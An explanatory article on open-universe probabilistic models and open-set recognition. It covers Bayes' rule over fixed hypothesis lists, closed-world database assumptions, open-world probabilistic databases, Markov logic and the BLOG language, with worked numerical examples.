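# Open-universe probabilistic models and open-set recognition in machine learning

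## Why a fixed list of hypotheses can give confident wrong answers

Open-universe probabilistic models and open-set recognition are approaches in statistics and machine learning for handling things that nobody listed in advance. Most statistical models start from a list, such as the objects in a scene, the groups in a population, or the labels that an image can carry, and assign all of their probability to the entries on it. An open-universe probability model does not fix which objects exist or how many there are, and infers both from data. Open-set recognition means correctly classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting inputs from classes that were not in the training data. Clustering models with no limit on the number of clusters are related, as are belief functions, a variant of probability theory in which some belief can stay outside every listed hypothesis.

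*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on dogs and cats that encounters a fox. It can answer only "dog" or "cat", and both are wrong. The methods above all allow for something like the fox, but for each one we need to establish exactly what it allows for and what it still leaves out.

### Bayes' rule over a list

Seeing why the room matters takes a little probability theory. Let H be a hypothesis and D some data. The prior, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before the data come in. The likelihood, P(D | H), is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. The posterior, P(H | D), is the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in, and Bayes' rule connects the three:

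P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / P(D)

The list enters through the denominator. If the hypotheses are H₁ to Hₙ, then

P(D) = P(H₁) × P(D | H₁) + … + P(Hₙ) × P(D | Hₙ)

Dividing by this total normalises the posteriors so that they sum to one. This is valid only if exactly one of the listed hypotheses is true. In *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft chapter of his probability textbook, the physicist E. T. Jaynes writes every probability as conditional on background information X, partly as a reminder of such assumptions. X includes the assumption that the list is complete. Data cannot revise this assumption, because every step of the calculation is conditional on it.

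Suppose there are three classes, each with a prior of 1/3, and a member of any class usually has a likelihood of around 0.1 under that class. The first of two inputs matches class 1 well, and the second matches none of the classes.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good match: likelihoods | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.033 |
| Good match: posteriors | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | |
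| No match: likelihoods | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 0.0000000033 |
| No match: posteriors | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | |

The two inputs have identical posteriors. For the second input, the posterior for class 1 is 10⁻⁸ / (10⁻⁸ + 10⁻¹² + 10⁻¹²), or about 0.9998, although the input is ten million times less probable under class 1 than a typical member would be. As Jaynes points out, a likelihood is not a probability of the hypothesis, and multiplying all the likelihoods by the same constant does not change the posterior. When an input fits every class worse by the same factor (here 10⁻⁷), that factor cancels.

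The figure 0.9998 is the correct probability of class 1 if the input comes from one of the three classes. The error comes when somebody reads it as the probability of class 1 without that condition.

Only the denominator P(D) still reflects the bad fit, because it is ten million times smaller in the second case. But a small P(D) does not by itself show that the fit is bad. Any particular sequence of fifty tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, which is no reason to think the coin is odd. A likelihood is small only relative to what the hypothesis would normally produce, which is why the example had to specify a typical value of 0.1.

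### Fifty bad widgets

Jaynes works through an example of the same problem in which the data arrive one piece at a time. A warehouse holds unlabeled boxes of widgets from eleven machines. Ten of the machines make one defective widget in six, and the eleventh makes one in three. An imaginary reasoning robot has to infer whether a given box came from the eleventh machine, starting from a prior probability of 1/11 that it did.

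Jaynes measures evidence in decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, so that pieces of evidence can be added. The prior that the box is a bad one is −10 decibels. Each defective widget adds 3 and each good one subtracts about 1. If five of the first twelve widgets are defective, the total is −10 + 15 − 7 = −2 decibels, a probability of about 0.4 that the box is bad.

Suppose the robot then tests fifty widgets and every one is defective. The evidence for "one in three defective" rises to +140 decibels, which puts its probability within about one part in 10¹⁴ of certainty. No one looking at these widgets would agree, because a machine with a one-in-three defect rate would produce fifty bad widgets in a row only about once in 7 × 10²³ attempts. The robot favors this hypothesis because it only compares the hypotheses on its list, and the result is about 10¹⁵ times less likely under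 the alternative, one in six. More data like this would make the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

Jaynes's remedy is to add the hypothesis that something has gone badly wrong with the machine and 99 per cent of its output is defective. He gives this a prior of one in a million. The new hypothesis makes no visible difference for the first few bad widgets. The odds on "one in three" keep rising to about ten to one at the seventh bad widget, then fall. Despite its low prior, the broken-machine hypothesis is more likely than not after eleven bad widgets in a row. By the fiftieth, the probability of "one in three" has dropped from near certainty to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

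In the calculation, the new entry stands for one definite defect rate, 99 in 100, even though its wording makes it nearly a catch-all. Suppose the machine is broken in a milder way, and 30 of the 50 widgets are defective. That result is far from one in three, but even further from 99 in 100, since 20 good widgets are next to impossible at that rate. The robot therefore returns to "one in three defective", with odds of about 1.2 million to one. A hypothesis can compete only if it assigns a likelihood to the data, and "something else" on its own assigns none.

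Jaynes says that a real problem always has hundreds of possibilities, and that a robot dogmatically limited to two will sometimes produce nonsense. For most purposes he still prefers a robot that believes its instructions, because its users can control it better. A robot that became sceptical unpredictably might reject a startling but true new fact. Responsibility then falls on the people who write the list. This is a fair defence of short lists where somebody is watching for results like the fifty bad widgets, but it is much weaker for a system that processes millions of inputs with nobody checking whether the hypotheses fit the data.

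### A prior of zero

What if the broken machine had started with a prior of zero instead of one in a million? Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and zero times anything is zero. The broken machine would have stayed at zero after eleven bad widgets, after fifty, and after a billion. Nor does it help to update in stages, since each posterior serves as the next prior and passes the zero on. (If every hypothesis with a positive prior gives the data zero probability, the rule produces 0/0 and no answer at all.)

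A tiny prior therefore behaves very differently from a prior of zero. If a hypothesis has a prior of one in a million, data that favour it by a factor of a million bring it to about even odds, but no data can raise a prior of zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended using priors of zero and one only for statements that logic alone settles. He would have given a small probability, perhaps one in a million, even to the moon being made of green cheese. He called this advice Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken.

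Cromwell's rule, which advises against giving a prior probability of zero to any hypothesis that could be true, helps only with hypotheses that somebody has thought of. A hypothesis that nobody has thought of is left out of the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule, which has the same effect as giving it a prior of zero.

### Mixtures and softmax

Two standard tools carry out this division over a fixed list as a matter of routine. One is the finite mixture model, which describes a varied population as a blend of simpler sub-populations. *Growth Mixture Modeling with Measurement Selection* (2017) traces an early major use to Karl Pearson in 1894. Each sub-population, or component, has its own probability density, and the density of the whole is their weighted sum:

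p(x) = w₁ f(x | θ₁) + … + w_G f(x | θ_G)

Here θ is a component's parameters, such as its mean and spread. The weights w are the components' shares of the population, so they are non-negative and sum to one. Peter Green, in *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017), notes that the number of components G is sometimes unknown too, but in the basic model it is fixed. Bayes' rule, with the weights as priors, then gives the probability that a point x came from a particular component.

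Suppose a model has two equally weighted components, both normal distributions (bell curves) with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 and 4. For a point at 4, the odds that it belongs to the second component are about 3,000 to one. A point at 10 plainly belongs to neither component. It lies six standard deviations from the nearer centre, and the second component's density there is about 66 million times lower than at its centre. Yet the model puts the odds that the point came from the second component at about 79 trillion to one. Confidence rises as the point moves away from both components because the first component's density falls even faster than the second's.

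The other tool is the softmax layer, the usual last step of a neural network that classifies. The network computes one raw score per class. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, nothing guarantees that these scores are non-negative or that they add up to one, so they cannot serve as probabilities as they stand. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score oᵢ and divides by the total:

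probability of class i = exp(oᵢ) / (exp(o₁) + … + exp(o_K))

Softmax converts scores into positive numbers that sum to one and keeps their order. Boltzmann used the formula in physics for the energy states of gas molecules, and Gibbs took it up in a 1902 work. Bridle (1989) argued in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks* for an output layer that gives a neural network proper probability distributions, and for a training score suited to them.

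If each score is the logarithm of prior times likelihood, softmax is Bayes' rule over K classes, so any factor common to all the classes cancels and only the differences between scores affect the result. Scores of 9.21, 0 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.9998, and so do scores of −90.79, −100 and −100. According to *Unknown Health States Recognition With Collective Decision Based Deep Learning Networks* (2023), a paper on diagnosing machinery faults, a fault of an unknown type therefore easily ends up in the most similar known class, with the top confidence score. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review, makes the same objection to the support vector machine, an older type of classifier that divides the whole input space in two with a flat boundary, so every possible input falls on one side or the other.

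These arguments from the form of the classifier show that confident errors *can* happen, but not how often. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) calls an input novel if the chance of drawing it as a training example is close to zero, and the softmax formula alone does not determine which scores a trained network will produce for such an input. If the scores were equal, softmax would give each of the three classes a probability of one third. That output would be ambiguous, because an input that resembles all three classes equally gets the same probabilities as an input that resembles none. Refusing to answer whenever the top probability is low therefore catches inputs that are ambiguous between known classes, but does not reject the prediction with probability 0.9998.

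The mixture does provide a way to detect unusual inputs. The denominator of its posterior is the total density p(x), which falls from about 0.2 at the point 4 to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ at the point 10. An ordinary softmax classifier models only the probability of each class given the input, so it has no estimate of how probable the input itself is.

### What can be missing from a list

"Not on the list" covers several different situations, and a method that deals with one of them may do nothing for another.

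The mildest case is a missing fact about a known object. For example, a database may have an entry for Bill but not record his birthplace. Open-world semantics in logic and databases handles this by treating an unrecorded statement as unknown, whereas a closed-world database would treat it as false.

Stuart Russell's review *Unifying Logic and Probability* (2015) describes a system given the facts that Bill is William's father and that Bill is Junior's father. A database would count exactly two children, because it assumes that different names refer to different people and that the names cover everybody. Without these assumptions, Bill could have one child or more, since William and Junior may be the same person and Bill may have other children whom no record mentions. Open-universe probability models, such as those written in the BLOG language, represent this uncertainty by putting a probability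 distribution on how many objects exist and which names refer to which objects.

The list can also lack the correct class. A classifier with no label for foxes can still register a fox's fur, ears and position in the picture, but it cannot classify the animal correctly. Open-set classifiers address this gap with a rule for rejecting the input. Belief functions can commit some belief to none of the listed hypotheses, and clustering models without a fixed limit on the number of clusters can open a new one.

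An input can look unfamiliar and still belong to a known class. Tamang and colleagues contrast the fox with a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, when the training pictures showed dogs on grass. "Dog" is still the right answer, so rejecting the picture would be a mistake. Whether something counts as a new object or a new class can also depend on how the model is set up. A stranger is one more object of a familiar kind for a program that finds faces in a crowd, but an unknown class for a program that names people from their faces, with one class per person.

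Last, the model's vocabulary may be unable to express the missing thing. Russell uses a model of houses, geological fault regions, earthquakes, burglaries and alarms. It can allow for houses that nobody has listed, but it assigns probabilities only to worlds that can be described in those terms. In this model, an alarm set off by a gas leak has no cause. None of the families solves this problem. Rejection and uncommitted belief can at most indicate that something did not fit. Russell describes learning new vocabulary from data as a harder problem, and says that little was known about how to make the computation feasible.

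## Open and closed worlds in logic and databases

A database that counts exactly two children for Bill, because its records name William and Junior, relies on three separate assumptions. People often run them together as "the closed world". The computer scientist Raymond Reiter spent several years pulling them apart, and Reiter (1984), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Relational Database Theory*, lists them side by side:

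- **Closed world:** a statement is false unless the database implies it.
- **Domain closure:** the only individuals that exist are the ones in the database.
- **Unique names:** different names refer to different individuals.

### Three assumptions on one table

Suppose a village health office keeps this table of residents and known typhoid carriers.

| Resident | Known carrier |
|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz | yes |
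| Ben Cole | yes |
| B. Cole | yes |
| Dora Lind | |

Under the closed-world assumption, Dora Lind is not a carrier, because nothing in the table implies that she is. Domain closure means there is no fifth person, such as an unregistered lodger. The unique-names assumption treats Ben Cole and B. Cole as two people, so the village has three known carriers. All three conclusions could easily be wrong. Typhoid carriers often have no symptoms, so a blank may only mean that nobody tested Dora.

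An airline timetable has the same form, but the first two assumptions are sensible for it. The airline decides which flights exist and publishes all of them, so a flight that isn't listed doesn't exist. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) concludes that Air Canada flight 103 does not connect Vancouver with Toulouse if no entry shows that it does. The unique-names assumption can still fail, since airlines sometimes sell seats on one aircraft under two flight numbers.

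We can drop each assumption and keep the others. Without the closed-world assumption, Dora may be a carrier, but there are still exactly four people. Without the unique-names assumption, the three carrier entries may refer to fewer than three people. The effect of dropping domain closure depends on which of Reiter's versions of the closed-world assumption is used. His 1977 rule negates only statements about named individuals, so on its own it allows an unregistered carrier. *A Sound and Sometimes Complete Query Evaluation Algorithm for Relational Databases* (Reiter, 1983) states in full a later version, in which only the rows of a table satisfy the relation. Under that version, an unregistered lodger may exist but cannot be a carrier.

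The assumptions also depend on each other. In Reiter's 1983 example, supplier A supplies part 1 and supplier B supplies part 2. To conclude that B does not supply part 1, we need both the closed-world assumption and the assumption that A and B are different suppliers.

People accept the closed world mainly because false statements are so numerous. Reiter's 1977 paper has a table with four teachers, three students and four rows saying who teaches whom. If somebody asks which teachers do not teach student B, ordinary logic gives no names, because the table contains no negative facts. To get the expected answer (teachers c and d) without a closed world, somebody would have to enter the eight negative facts by hand, and in a large database the negative facts would far outnumber the positive ones. Reiter says explicitly that the closed world requires a database with no gaps in what it records,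 a condition he thought most applications met.

Even then, the closed-world rule can lead to a contradiction. Suppose the office knows that Dora or her neighbour Eli is a carrier, but not which. Neither "Dora is a carrier" nor "Eli is a carrier" follows from what it knows, so the rule makes both false, which contradicts the original fact. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent Horn database, which may contain facts and if-then rules but no "either this or that" conclusions. In *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, Reiter (1981) calls the closed world by far the hardest of the three assumptions to formalise.

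### SQL and OWL

SQL, the standard query language for relational databases, follows the closed-world assumption. A query for residents not on the list of carriers returns Dora Lind, and a count of the carrier rows returns three.

OWL, the web ontology language, takes the opposite approach. It is meant for descriptions that many people publish independently, so any page may be incomplete, and two pages may use different names for the same thing. An OWL reasoner cannot conclude from the village facts that Dora is healthy, that nobody else exists, or even that there are two carriers. The author has to add any missing information, using the property *differentFrom* to state that two names refer to different individuals, *sameAs* to state that they refer to the same one, and another construct to declare a list complete.

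SQL uses the value NULL to mark an entry as unknown. Comparisons with NULL evaluate to "unknown" rather than true or false. If a resident's home town is NULL, the condition "the town is Leeds or the town is not Leeds" evaluates to unknown, so SQL leaves the row out of the result, even though the condition holds whatever the town is. Reiter objected in 1983 to three-valued schemes that fail on such trivially true statements.

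His alternative was to name the unknown individual without assuming that the name refers to someone not already named. If an anonymous sample tests positive, the office adds a carrier called w, who may be Ana, Dora or somebody else. The database then no longer implies that Dora is healthy, because she might be w. Only w's identity is left open, and the rest of the table stays closed.

### Unlisted facts with probability zero

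Adding probabilities to a database does not by itself open it. A standard probabilistic database attaches a probability to each row and treats the rows as independent. A possible world is then one selection of facts that hold, and its probability is

P(world) = product of p over the facts that hold × product of (1 − p) over the facts that do not

A probabilistic database still makes the closed-world assumption. It assigns p = 0 to any fact with no row, so every world that contains that fact has probability zero.

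*Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (Ceylan, Darwiche and Van den Broeck, 2016) illustrates a problem with the closed-world assumption using a small table of films and couples. Pitt appeared in *Mr. & Mrs. Smith* with probability 0.5, Jolie did with probability 0.7, and the two are a couple with probability 0.8. The probability that they are a couple who starred in the same film is therefore 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28. The computed probability that *any* couple starred in the same film is also 0.28, because no other couple has all the necessary rows in the table. It should be higher, since there are many other couples in the world.

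Claims with a probability of zero can't be distinguished by their probabilities, even if the table has more evidence for some than for others. The table lists W. Smith and J. Smith as appearing in *Ali*, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, and lacks only the row that makes them a couple. It has none of the three facts for Thornton and Aniston. Both pairs get a probability of zero, as does the contradiction "somebody was in a film and was not in it".

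This matters because many such databases are built by software that extracts facts from the web and discards most of them. In NELL, one such system, 99 per cent of the stored facts have a probability above 0.91, because facts below a threshold never enter the database. Storing everything is impractical, since Ceylan and colleagues calculate that one probability for every possible pair of siblings among seven billion people would take up 196 exabytes. A fact missing from NELL may therefore be one that the software found and gave a fairly high probability.

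These systems also conflict with Bayes' rule. They keep adding facts as they process text, and each addition raises a probability from zero to a positive value. As the previous section explained, no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

### An interval for each unlisted fact

Ceylan and colleagues address this problem by letting each unlisted fact have any probability from 0 up to a bound λ. The threshold below which the software discards facts is a natural choice for λ. A λ-completion fills in all the missing probabilities, producing an ordinary probabilistic database. The open database represents all possible λ-completions, so a query has a lowest and a highest probability instead of a single value.

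There are infinitely many completions, but *On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (2019) explains that their distributions form a closed convex set and that the bounds on a query's probability always come from the set's extreme points. For queries without negation, the lower bound is the closed-world answer, and the upper bound comes from giving every unlisted fact probability λ.

With λ = 0.1, the probability that the Smiths are a couple who starred in *Ali* ranges from 0 to 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.054. The upper bound for Thornton and Aniston in the same film is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, and for the contradiction it is still 0, so the three cases now have different upper bounds. Ceylan and colleagues report similar results on part of NELL, where "Pattinson worked for the director Hardwicke" and "Pattinson worked for some director" both had probability zero although both are true.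 With λ = 0.3, their upper bounds are 0.51 and 0.82. The lower bounds stay at zero, so the results rank the two statements sensibly but don't show how probable either one is.

The intervals can also become very wide. For example, if 100 unlisted facts each have a probability of at most 0.01, the probability that at least one is true has a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of about 0.63. The upper bound is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, where 0.99¹⁰⁰ is the probability that the facts are all false when each has a probability of 0.01.

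| Unlisted facts | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.634 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.993 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.99996 |

The bound λ applies to each unlisted fact separately, not to their total. With n unlisted facts, up to nλ can hold on average, and this limit grows with the domain. For a relation between two people, it grows with the square of the population, since ten people make 100 ordered pairs and 32 make 1,024. At that point, the probability that at least one unlisted fact holds can be anywhere from 0 to nearly 1, so the database gives almost no information about it.

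(The figure of 0.63 also relies on independence. If at most one of the 100 facts could hold, the upper bound would be 1, and if they all held or failed together it would be 0.01.)

Ceylan and colleagues regard tightening the bounds as a key challenge and suggest, among other things, limiting the average probability of the unlisted facts. If the average over the 100 facts is at most 0.001, the worst case is ten facts at 0.01 and ninety at zero, and the upper bound falls from 0.63 to 0.096. With a fixed limit on the average, however, the upper bound still loosens as the domain grows. Holding it steady requires a limit on the total probability, and setting that limit requires knowledge of how much is missing.

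Many queries take little more computation on an open database than on a closed one, because all unlisted facts of the same kind have the same upper bound. An algorithm can work out one of them and raise the result to a power, as in the 0.99¹⁰⁰ above. Ceylan and colleagues prove that queries without negation are either solvable in time linear in the size of the database or belong to a class of counting problems with no known efficient method, and that the dividing line is the same as for closed databases. Queries with negation are harder because a fact that makes one part of the query true may make another part false, so setting the probability of every unlisted fact to λ may not give the maximum. They construct one such query that is easy on a closed database but NP-complete on an open one.

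### Infinitely many possible facts

The open database of Ceylan and colleagues drops the closed-world assumption but keeps domain closure, with a fixed, finite list of individuals. Dora may now be a carrier, but the unregistered lodger still cannot exist in the model. *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (Grohe and Lindner, 2018) makes the list of individuals infinite, so that it could contain all integers, real numbers or strings of letters. Each possible database still has finitely many rows.

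One example is a database of office temperatures from unreliable sensors. If no reading falls between 20.2 °C and 20.5 °C, a closed database gives any temperature in that range a probability of zero. Similarly, if one office has always been at least 0.1 °C cooler than another in the recorded data, the closed database gives zero probability both to it being 0.05 °C cooler and to it being 10 °C warmer, although the first is intuitively far more likely.

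A uniform bound no longer works with infinitely many facts. If infinitely many independent facts each had a probability of 0.01, then infinitely many of them would hold with probability 1, and no finite database could contain them. *Independence in Infinite Probabilistic Databases* (2020) gives the example of facts that each have a probability of 1/2. The probability of any particular finite database is then 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × ... = 0.

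The probabilities must therefore shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. If the first unlisted fact has a probability of 0.01 and each later one has half the probability of the one before, the probabilities sum to 0.02, and the probability that at least one fact holds is just under 0.02. An infinite list can thus give a tighter answer than 100 facts with a flat bound, because somebody has specified which missing facts are more likely than others. In practice, the hard part is choosing these probabilities, such as deciding whether an unlisted surname of nine letters should be less likely than one of six, and by how much.

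Grohe and Lindner require that such an extension keep the original probabilities when conditioned on the original set of possible databases. They also show that a program can approximate answers to any desired accuracy by using only the first so many facts, because the tail of the sum is small. In the halving example, all the facts after the tenth add at most 0.00002.

Allowing an infinite supply of individuals still leaves Reiter's unique-names assumption in place. In this framework each individual serves as its own name, so different strings always refer to different individuals. The framework can include the lodger, but it still treats Ben Cole and B. Cole as two people. Deciding whether they are the same person is the problem of record linkage, which needs its own methods.

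Newer work has not settled on one approach. *Databases with Missing Values that are Governed by Missingness Mechanisms* (2026) still takes its values from fixed, finite domains, and its possible worlds differ in which candidate row they take from each block of alternatives. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) uses a knowledge base of constraints instead of a single distribution. Some constraints are logical statements that must hold with probability 1, and others are bounds on averages. To test a claim about a probability, a program adds it to the constraints and checks whether they are still consistent. As with the intervals above, several values may be possible.

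### Markov logic and the number of objects

Databases attach probabilities to single facts. Markov logic attaches weights to general statements, such as "smoking causes cancer". In ordinary first-order logic, one healthy smoker makes the world impossible if the knowledge base contains that statement. In Markov logic, as Domingos and Lowd (2019), in *Unifying Logical and Statistical AI with Markov Logic*, explain, an exception only makes the world less probable. The formula is

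P(world) = exp(w₁n₁ + … + w_F n_F) / Z

where wᵢ is the weight of statement i, nᵢ is the number of cases in which it holds in that world, and Z is the total over all worlds, which makes the probabilities sum to one.

A model with one person, Anna, and one rule, "if Anna smokes, she gets cancer", with a weight of 1.5, has four possible worlds. Only the world where she smokes and doesn't get cancer breaks the rule. That world has a score of e⁰ = 1 and the other three have scores of e¹·⁵ ≈ 4.48 each, so the scores sum to Z ≈ 14.4. The world that breaks the rule therefore has a probability of about 0.07, and each of the others has a probability of about 0.31. If we learn that Anna smokes, the probability that she gets cancer is 4.48 / 5.48, or about 0.82. A higher weight would bring this probability closer to 1.

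To use the formula, we need a list of the people it applies to. Domingos and Lowd say that users of Markov logic typically assume unique names, domain closure, and a known constant as the value of every function. Together, these assumptions keep the number of worlds finite. Domingos and Lowd consider them reasonable for most practical applications and note that extensions exist for domains where they fail.

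The main complaint about Markov logic concerns what happens when the list changes. *Unifying Logic and Probability* objects that weights trained on one number of objects do not carry over to another, and that adding irrelevant objects can shift a prediction by any amount. Milch and Russell (2007), in *First-Order Probabilistic Languages*, give an example that is easy to check by hand. One researcher in five is brilliant. A brilliant researcher's paper gets accepted with probability 0.8, and anyone else's with probability 0.3. If every researcher in the training data has exactly one paper, a learning algorithm may settle on these weights for each pair of researcher and paper:

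| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Not brilliant | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

These factors are multiplied together, so their logarithms correspond to the w's in the formula. For a researcher with one paper, the totals give the right prior of 0.2. For a researcher with two papers, the table applies twice, which squares the totals to 0.04 and 0.64. The probability of brilliance falls to 0.04 / 0.68, or about 0.06, although nobody has learned whether either paper was accepted. With ten papers, it would be about one in a million.

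Actual evidence can then move the probability in the wrong direction. After one accepted paper, the probability that the researcher is brilliant is 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.4, which is correct. After two accepted papers, the same weights give 0.0256 / 0.0832, or about 0.31, so the second acceptance lowers the probability when it should raise it to 0.64.

Milch and Russell compare this with a directed model, which stores the prior of 0.2 and the acceptance probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 separately. In the directed model, a paper that may or may not have been accepted contributes a factor of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 if the researcher is brilliant and 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 if not, so it doesn't change the probability that the researcher is brilliant.

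Researchers in statistical relational learning, the field to which Markov logic belongs, disputed Russell's criticism in a published letter. They argued that Markov logic includes first-order Bayesian networks as a special case, so it can handle varying numbers of objects whenever those networks can. Russell's printed answer addressed other points in the letter but not this one. Domingos and Lowd later gave the argument in more detail. A user can normalise the weights locally, so that each conditional distribution sums to one, which amounts to entering the directed model's numbers as weights. They add that Markov logic works well in practice even without this step, because the number of relations per object tends to vary much less between datasets than the number of objects does, and the factors contributed by irrelevant objects cancel.

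The example supports part of this reply. Adding a second researcher with fifty papers does not affect the first, because the second researcher's factors cancel. The problem arises when the *same* researcher has more papers, which is variation in the number of relations per object, and people differ a great deal in how much they publish. Milch and Russell advise training such models on data that is as varied in this respect as the data they will later be used on.

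Local normalisation solves the problem but loses some of the advantage of Markov logic. A directed model cannot contain cycles, so it has trouble with a statement like "if Anna likes Bob, Bob probably likes Anna", where each side depends on the other. Freely chosen weights make that statement easy to write down, but its effect on the probabilities then depends on how many people are on the list.

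## Probability models with an unknown number of objects: the BLOG language

*BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced Bayesian logic, or BLOG, a language that, unlike Markov logic, does not need a complete list of objects. A BLOG program describes a random process that builds a possible world step by step. Some steps determine facts about objects and others add new objects, so the number of objects is random, with a prior that data can revise. According to *Unifying Logic and Probability*, separating the existence of objects from their properties also avoids the trouble Markov logic has when the number of objects changes.

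A language with a fixed list of objects can represent uncertainty about how many exist, up to a point. The modeller lists every object that might exist and gives each one a yes-or-no variable for whether it does. Milch and Russell point out that the modeller must then write the rest of the model so that objects that don't exist never affect anything, for instance by being named as a paper's author.

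### A short program

An urn contains between one and four balls, and each ball is equally likely to be blue or green. Somebody draws a blue ball, puts it back, and then draws a green one. How many balls are in the urn? The program below is adapted from one in *Swift* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2016), a paper about a compiler for BLOG.

```
1  type Ball; type Draw; type Color;
2  distinct Color Blue, Green;
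3  distinct Draw D1, D2;
4  #Ball ~ UniformInt(1, 4);
5  random Color color(Ball b) ~ Categorical({Blue -> 0.5, Green -> 0.5});
6  random Ball drawn(Draw d) ~ UniformChoice({b for Ball b});
7  obs color(drawn(D1)) = Blue;
8  obs color(drawn(D2)) = Green;
9  query size({b for Ball b});
```

Line 1 declares the types of object. Lines 2 and 3 introduce the guaranteed objects, which exist in every possible world and all differ from one another. Early versions of BLOG used the keyword *guaranteed* instead of *distinct*. Line 4 is a number statement, which gives the distribution of the number of balls. The symbol ~ means "has the distribution".

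Lines 5 and 6 are dependency statements, which set the values of functions. Every ball gets a colour, and each draw picks one of the existing balls, with every ball equally likely. Lines 7 and 8 contain the evidence, and line 9 contains the query, which is for the number of balls.

The balls have no names of their own, and the program refers to them only as "the ball drawn in D1" and "the ball drawn in D2", which may be the same ball. The program drops the assumptions of domain closure and unique names for the balls but keeps them for the colours and the draws.

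Number statements don't need an upper limit. With *Poisson(6)* in line 4, the probability of k balls would be e⁻⁶ × 6ᵏ / k!, which is positive for every whole number k. This includes zero, with probability about 0.0025, so the set of balls could be empty. *Probabilistic Modeling Using BLOG* (Li, 2014), a set of summer-school slides, shows a program with a bug because it picks from a set that may be empty. When the set is empty, BLOG returns *null*, so the program needs an extra condition to handle this case.

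Evidence can also concern objects that nobody has named yet. Suppose a radar screen shows three blips. Li's aircraft-tracking program has the line *obs {b for Blip b} = {B1, B2, B3}*, which states that exactly three blips exist and names them. It does not specify which aircraft produced which blip. BLOG treats B1 as a random choice among all the blips, B2 as a random choice among the rest, and so on.

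### Building one world

In the urn program, the balls all come from one number statement. Objects can also generate other objects. Russell's model of earthquakes and burglaries has between one and three geological fault regions, with equal probability, and each region has between zero and four houses, again with equal probability. In BLOG, the second number statement is

#House(FaultRegion = r) ~ UniformInt(0, 4)

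BLOG applies this statement once for every region r. *FaultRegion* is called an origin function because it links each house to the region that generated it.

Each region has an earthquake with probability 0.002, and each house has a burglary with probability 0.003. The alarm in a house sounds with probability 0.9 if there is both a burglary and an earthquake, 0.8 for a burglary alone, 0.4 for an earthquake alone and 0.01 for neither. One run of the process might go like this:

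| Step | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Number of regions | 2 | 1/3 |
| Earthquake in region 1 | no | 0.998 |
| Earthquake in region 2 | no | 0.998 |
| Number of houses in region 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Number of houses in region 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Burglary in the house in region 1 | no | 0.997 |
| Burglary in the house in region 2 | yes | 0.003 |
| Alarm in the house in region 1 | silent | 0.99 |
| Alarm in the house in region 2 | sounds | 0.8 |

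The probability of this world is the product of the last column, about 0.0000315. (Russell's version of the table stops before the alarms, where the product is 0.0000397.) The early steps determine which later steps occur. If the first step had produced three regions, the process would have needed further steps to sample whether the third region had an earthquake and how many houses it contained.

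Russell says that exactly 317,680,374 worlds have positive probability in this model, which we can check by hand. A house has four possible states, since there may or may not be a burglary and the alarm may or may not sound. A region with h houses therefore has 4ʰ combinations, and summing over zero to four houses gives 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341. Each region may or may not have an earthquake, which doubles this to 682. There can be one, two or three regions, so the total is 682 + 682² + 682³ = 317,680,374.

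We can multiply the probabilities in this way only if each world can be built in exactly one way. BLOG ensures this by making each object's origin part of the object. For example, a house is represented as "the third house generated by region 2" rather than just "house 7", and region 2 is in turn "the second region generated by the first number statement". We can therefore read off from a finished world how many objects each step added, and reconstruct the only sequence of steps that leads to it.

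If the houses were instead numbered from a single list, in any order, a layout with one house in each of two regions could arise in two ways, with house 1 in either region. A layout with four houses in each of three regions could arise in 12! / (4! × 4! × 4!) = 34,650 ways. To compute its probability, a program would have to find all of these ways and add up their probabilities.

### When a program defines a single distribution

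A set of probability statements can easily fail to define a distribution, or can define more than one. The main theoretical result about BLOG is that every well-formed program defines exactly one probability distribution over possible worlds, even when the number of objects has no limit. According to Russell, a well-formed program must have no cyclic dependencies and no infinitely receding chains of ancestors.

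When dependency statements form a cycle, they may allow infinitely many distributions or none. If A copies the value of B and B copies the value of A, the two must agree, but they could both be true with any probability from 0 to 1. If A copies B and B takes the opposite value to A, no world satisfies both statements, so no distribution exists.

A chain of dependencies with no beginning causes a similar problem, even though it contains no cycle. Suppose a lamp's state each day is a copy of its state the day before, and there is no first day. The lamp is either always on or always off, but the model doesn't determine the probability of each. Adding a first day with a 50 per cent chance of "on" would fix this. Li lists two further requirements: a program must be able to evaluate every expression in finitely many steps, and a random function cannot take arbitrary real numbers as arguments, because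 there are uncountably many of them.

In a well-formed program, each variable in each world comes at the end of some finite list in which every entry depends only on earlier ones. The table of regions and houses is one such list. The probability of all the values on a list is the product of each value's probability given the earlier values, and these products together determine the distribution.

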